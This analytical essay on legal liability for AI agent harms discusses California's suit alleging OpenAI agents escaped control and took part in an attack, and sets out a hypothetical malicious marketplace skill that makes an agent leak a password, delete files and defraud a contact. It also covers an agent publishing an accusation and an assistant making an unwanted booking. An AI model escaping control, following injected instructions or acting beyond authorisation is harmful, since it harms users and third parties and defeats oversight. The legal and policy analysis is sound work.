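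The Munich court's reasoning about control would fit Muse or a dot, which one company designs and runs, but it fits OpenClaw poorly because no single party controls OpenClaw. The concern about leaving victims without a remedy still applies fully. When an agent published a blog post accusing Scott Shambaugh of prejudice, no newspaper or website had made the accusation first, so Shambaugh had almost no one to complain to except the agent's anonymous operator.

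### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over July's break-in at Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. According to the suit, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these cases.

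The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

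Bonta relies on two laws. One prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, which he says include OpenAI's assurances about safety. The other concerns public nuisance, which is interference with rights that a community shares. Public nuisance law could matter for agents generally, because the people harmed don't need to have bought anything from the defendant. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

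*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has found. That could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it doesn't show that they were adequate or answer the claim that OpenAI misled people.

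California wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. That is trivial for OpenAI, though a court might count many more violations. The other remedies would hurt the company more. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reported that the state also wants a court order against the alleged practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and any profits from those practices.

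Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT's users. Two of the lawsuit's ten counts rest on product liability, and these matter most, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. If a court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, people elsewhere in the United States could try the same argument against other AI companies.

In California's case there is no doubt about whom to sue, which is rarely true when an OpenClaw agent causes harm.

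### A hard case

Suppose Anna, the OpenClaw user in the Netherlands, runs the free version on her laptop and pays an American company for each use of its model. She has no security product. She installs a free parcel-tracking skill from ClawHub that passed the marketplace's scans. The skill's instructions make the agent send her email password to a criminal and delete her family photos. The criminal then emails Ben from Anna's account asking to borrow €2,000, and Ben sends the money.

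The criminal owes both of them compensation but has disappeared. The directive doesn't cover the volunteers who wrote OpenClaw. The directive can treat an online marketplace like a shop, but only if the marketplace lets consumers make contracts with traders and appears to be the supplier itself or to control the supplier. ClawHub, which offers free skills from named accounts, probably doesn't meet these conditions.

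That leaves the model provider, which does supply its software commercially. Anna could argue that its model was defective because it followed instructions that no parcel tracker would need. The criminal's part in the damage wouldn't reduce the provider's liability, although Anna's own carelessness might. If she won, she could recover the cost of restoring her photos, provided she had no backup. Ben would get nothing under the directive, because he lost only money. He could sue Anna under ordinary Dutch law, but few people would take a friend to court over this, and he would have to show that she was careless in trusting a skill that had passed the official marketplace's checks.

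### Platform vendors as the cheapest source of protection

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. It should therefore tend to put losses on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the accident at the least expense. Applied to agents, the argument runs like this:

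1. The duty to prevent harm should fall on whoever can do so most cheaply.
2. A platform vendor can build containment once for everyone, while users would each have to learn how to set it up.
3. Most users keep the default settings, and the vendor can choose safe ones.
4. Platform vendors should therefore build containment and turn it on for agents.

Some invented figures show how the calculation works. Suppose 100,000 people run agents at home and together lose $10 million a year. If each spent two hours a year on security, their time would be worth $5 million at $25 an hour, and they might halve the losses. A vendor might spend $3 million and prevent four-fifths of the losses.

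| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Each user | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| The platform vendor | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |

The table leaves out the value of the tasks that containment prevents. If the vendor's sandbox blocked tasks worth $6 million to users, the total would rise to $11 million, and doing nothing would be better. Microsoft can measure what a sandbox costs to build, but it can't easily tell what full access is worth to Anna.

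Vendors can largely meet this objection by containing agents by default and letting users loosen the restrictions. People who need more access would lose a few minutes changing the settings, and everyone else would be protected without needing to understand them. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined Calabresi's test in a way that supports this arrangement, asking which party was best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. The vendor can set the default because it knows more about the general risk, while Anna can choose the exceptions that suit her tasks, which she knows better than the vendor does.

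It is less certain that the platform vendor is the cheapest avoider, because OpenClaw's maintainers could simply turn on the sandbox they already have. Platform vendors still have an advantage because they can contain agents whose developers don't care about safety, if the operating system recognises those agents.

Containment would probably have worked in Anna's case, because a sandbox that let the agent reach only her mail service and parcel companies would have kept it away from her photos and the criminal's server. But a better-written malicious skill could have told the agent to email Ben itself, through the account it was allowed to use.

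Ben would then still need someone to pay him. If Microsoft had to compensate everyone harmed by an agent on Windows, it would have a strong reason to improve its containment and an equally strong reason to block any agent it hadn't approved. A narrower duty to supply containment and turn it on would avoid most of the pressure to block agents, but Ben could then claim from Microsoft only if it had failed in that duty.

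### Independent firms, so that sellers don't police themselves

Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October for separating the "supply of intelligence" from the "authority over it", according to ClawBeat's *Microsoft says AI agents are like insider threats* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report. The company whose model determines what an agent tries to do shouldn't also decide what the agent is allowed to do. Many businesses likewise don't let the person who makes payments audit the accounts.

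The argument has four premises:

1. A company that profits from an agent has reasons to overlook its faults and to avoid restricting it.
2. Models can't reliably restrain themselves.
3. An outside firm doesn't have the seller's reasons to look away.
4. An outside firm can also hold agents from different companies to the same standard.

If all four premises are true, the power to limit or stop an agent should belong to someone other than its seller. California alleges that OpenAI disclosed 27 of more than 80 incidents. If so, OpenAI did not report fully on itself, which supports the premise about sellers. But OpenAI has not yet had the chance to contest the allegations in court, and some of the difference might come from how it defined an incident.

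The premise about outside firms is the weak one, because security firms also have commercial interests. Applied strictly, Nadella's principle would also stop Microsoft from supervising its own Copilot.

Supporters can answer that a supervisor may have interests of its own, as long as they differ from the seller's. A security firm that misses an attack should lose customers, which gives it a reason to look hard, but only if customers find out. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) describes a record of 59 agent incidents since July 2025, published by the security firm Manifold. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and a security control detected only 11 of the 59. Such a list probably makes the controls look worse than they are, because attacks they stop may never become public. But if failures take more than two months to surface, customers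 can't punish them quickly.

A more basic problem is that Anna never hired a security firm, so no firm had agreed to watch her agent. A government could require every new computer to come with an independent monitor, but somebody, most obviously the platform vendor, would have to install it and pay for it. Independence is therefore a good rule for choosing who supervises a company's agents, but it doesn't give anyone a duty towards people who have bought no supervision, or towards Ben, who would never have been the customer.

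### The people and companies that deploy agents

Schneier argues that AI agents are agents of "the person or organization that deploys them", and that the law should treat them that way. A company is already liable for errors in summaries that its human writers produce, and has to honour contracts that its representatives sign. Schneier argues that the same rules should apply when AI does the work. If using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with AI even where the AI was worse.

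This is convincing for businesses. The travel agency whose agent reveals a customer's illness chose the agent, profits from it and can insure against its mistakes. According to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expect courts to ask whether whoever deployed an agent had authorised its conduct. But the deployer may not be the only one to pay. In a case their analysis describes, a court let discrimination claims proceed against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using it.

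With hosted agents, it isn't always clear who the deployer is. Vogel recounts that the investor Jason Yeh asked an assistant called Instinct to look for open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and Yeh had to pay a $200 cancellation fee. Yeh started the task, but Instinct's maker designed and ran the assistant. Schneier asks a similar question about a planned shopping agent from Visa and OpenAI, and doubts that people will trust it if Visa won't take responsibility for unwanted purchases. His reasoning suggests that the company should be responsible in such cases, because it controls the agent and makes money from it.

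Anna is much less like an employer, because she earns nothing from her agent, can't train it, and has no customers among whom to spread the cost of an accident. A criminal's skill also took control of her agent, so holding her responsible is a little like holding someone responsible for a letter that a thief wrote on their notepaper.

But Ben had even less to do with it. Anna chose to install an agent that could read her email and act on what it read, and she chose the skill. If one of the two has to bear the loss, it should be Anna. Schneier's rule wouldn't stop her from trying to recover the money from whoever supplied the faulty part, but the only candidates here are a criminal who has vanished, volunteers who disclaim liability and a model provider with good lawyers. If insurers agreed to cover agents, home insurance could spread the loss, as it often does when someone's dog bites a visitor.

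Making Anna pay would do little to prevent the next theft, because most home users won't hear of the rule until they have already caused damage. A company that expects to pay damages, by contrast, can hire someone to secure its agents.

### Duties shared along the chain

Cloud computing offers a way to divide the work. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), by the analysts Dave Vellante and Krista Case, explains that a cloud provider secures its own infrastructure and each customer secures what they put on it. Early customers often thought the provider took care of everything, and Amazon had to teach them otherwise.

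Vellante and Case believe agents need something broader, because authority over an agent is spread across models, platforms, clouds, partners and customers. They want the parties to settle who may do what, who can stop the agent, who can prove what happened and who pays.

The parties to an open agent should share the duty, each answering for the part it controls, because each can prevent some failures that the others can't. It would be unfair to make one party answer for parts it doesn't control, and wasteful to excuse the others from easy precautions.

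In Anna's case, ClawHub could have examined the skill more carefully, and the model could have refused to send a password to a stranger. A sandbox turned on by default could have blocked the upload. Anna could have given the agent a separate mailbox. If each of these four precautions stopped half of all such attacks, and they failed independently, only one attack in 16 would succeed. In practice the failures would overlap, because instructions that get past a scanner built on a language model may also get past the agent's model. Several imperfect precautions would still be much better than one.

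A cloud provider and its customer divide their duties by contract, but Ben has no contract with anyone in Anna's chain. When he asks for his money, each party can claim that the failure was in someone else's part. Even professionals can leave responsibility unclear. Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, ran a simulated crisis for senior executives and found that the contracts with suppliers didn't settle who would answer for an agent's error. The executives had assumed that someone was responsible for oversight without assigning the job. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that contracts between businesses don't bind consumers.

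When several companies are liable for the same damage, the law usually makes them jointly liable. Under the Product Liability Directive, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. If the same rule covered Ben's kind of loss, he wouldn't have to work out which part had failed.

Joint liability has a drawback, because victims will sue whoever has the most money. In Anna's chain that is the model provider, which might end up paying for ClawHub's carelessness. It could respond by raising its prices or refusing requests from OpenClaw. Lawmakers could limit this by making each company jointly liable only if it had neglected a specific duty, such as acting on reports of a malicious skill. That would be fairer to the provider, but if no company had neglected its duty, Ben would again go uncompensated.

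Vogel's proposal for consumer assistants is more practical. Before releasing an agent, a company should decide who investigates unauthorised actions, who can halt them and how users get their money back. This suits Muse or Instinct. But only Anna releases her combination of agent, model and skill, so no one else can make those decisions for it.

### Competition and the freedom to run one's own software

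Liability is harder on small projects than on large companies. Suppose 300,000 people ran OpenClaw and each year one in a thousand had a loss like Ben's. The claims would total €600,000 a year, which OpenAI could easily pay but which might end a volunteer project. The maintainers would probably stop publishing the software or hand it to a company that could afford insurance. The directive prevents this by excluding free software, but that leaves the victims to bear the losses.

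Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed a middle course that, according to Vogel, would extend America's anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. Recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so volunteers who made honest mistakes would face little legal risk, though maintainers who kept a dangerous default for years after repeated warnings might face more.

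A duty to contain agents can also give companies a reason to exclude them. Amazon has tried to keep outside agents off its site, and banks now face a similar choice. In October, several banks reported that personal agents were operating inside customers' accounts. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase said the bank wouldn't admit unvetted outside agents, and Schwab was blocking unauthorised ones. The White House adviser David Sacks objected that customers had shared their data willingly and that these cases were "in no way cyberattacks".

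The banks have good reason to be cautious, since they may have to refund customers after a fraud. But if vetting is expensive, or requires a company that can sign a contract, they will approve agents from Meta and OpenAI but not OpenClaw. Banks could reduce this effect by publishing technical conditions that any agent can meet, such as using a login that can view a balance but can't move money.

People who run their own software can inspect it, change it and keep using it after the company that made it stops supporting it. These substantial benefits are a good reason to let adults take risks with their own files, but a weaker reason to let them take risks with other people's money and secrets. Rules could reflect this distinction by letting Anna's agent rearrange her photos unsupervised but requiring it to ask before it writes to Ben.

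A default that users can turn off preserves most of this freedom, but the law must then settle who pays for harm after someone turns it off. For the products it covers, the directive sensibly lets courts reduce an injured person's compensation for their own fault but not for someone else's. If Anna had bought a defective agent and carelessly disabled its sandbox, a court could reduce her compensation for the lost photos. If the agent had also deleted Ben's photos from a folder he shared with her, he could still claim in full from the manufacturer.
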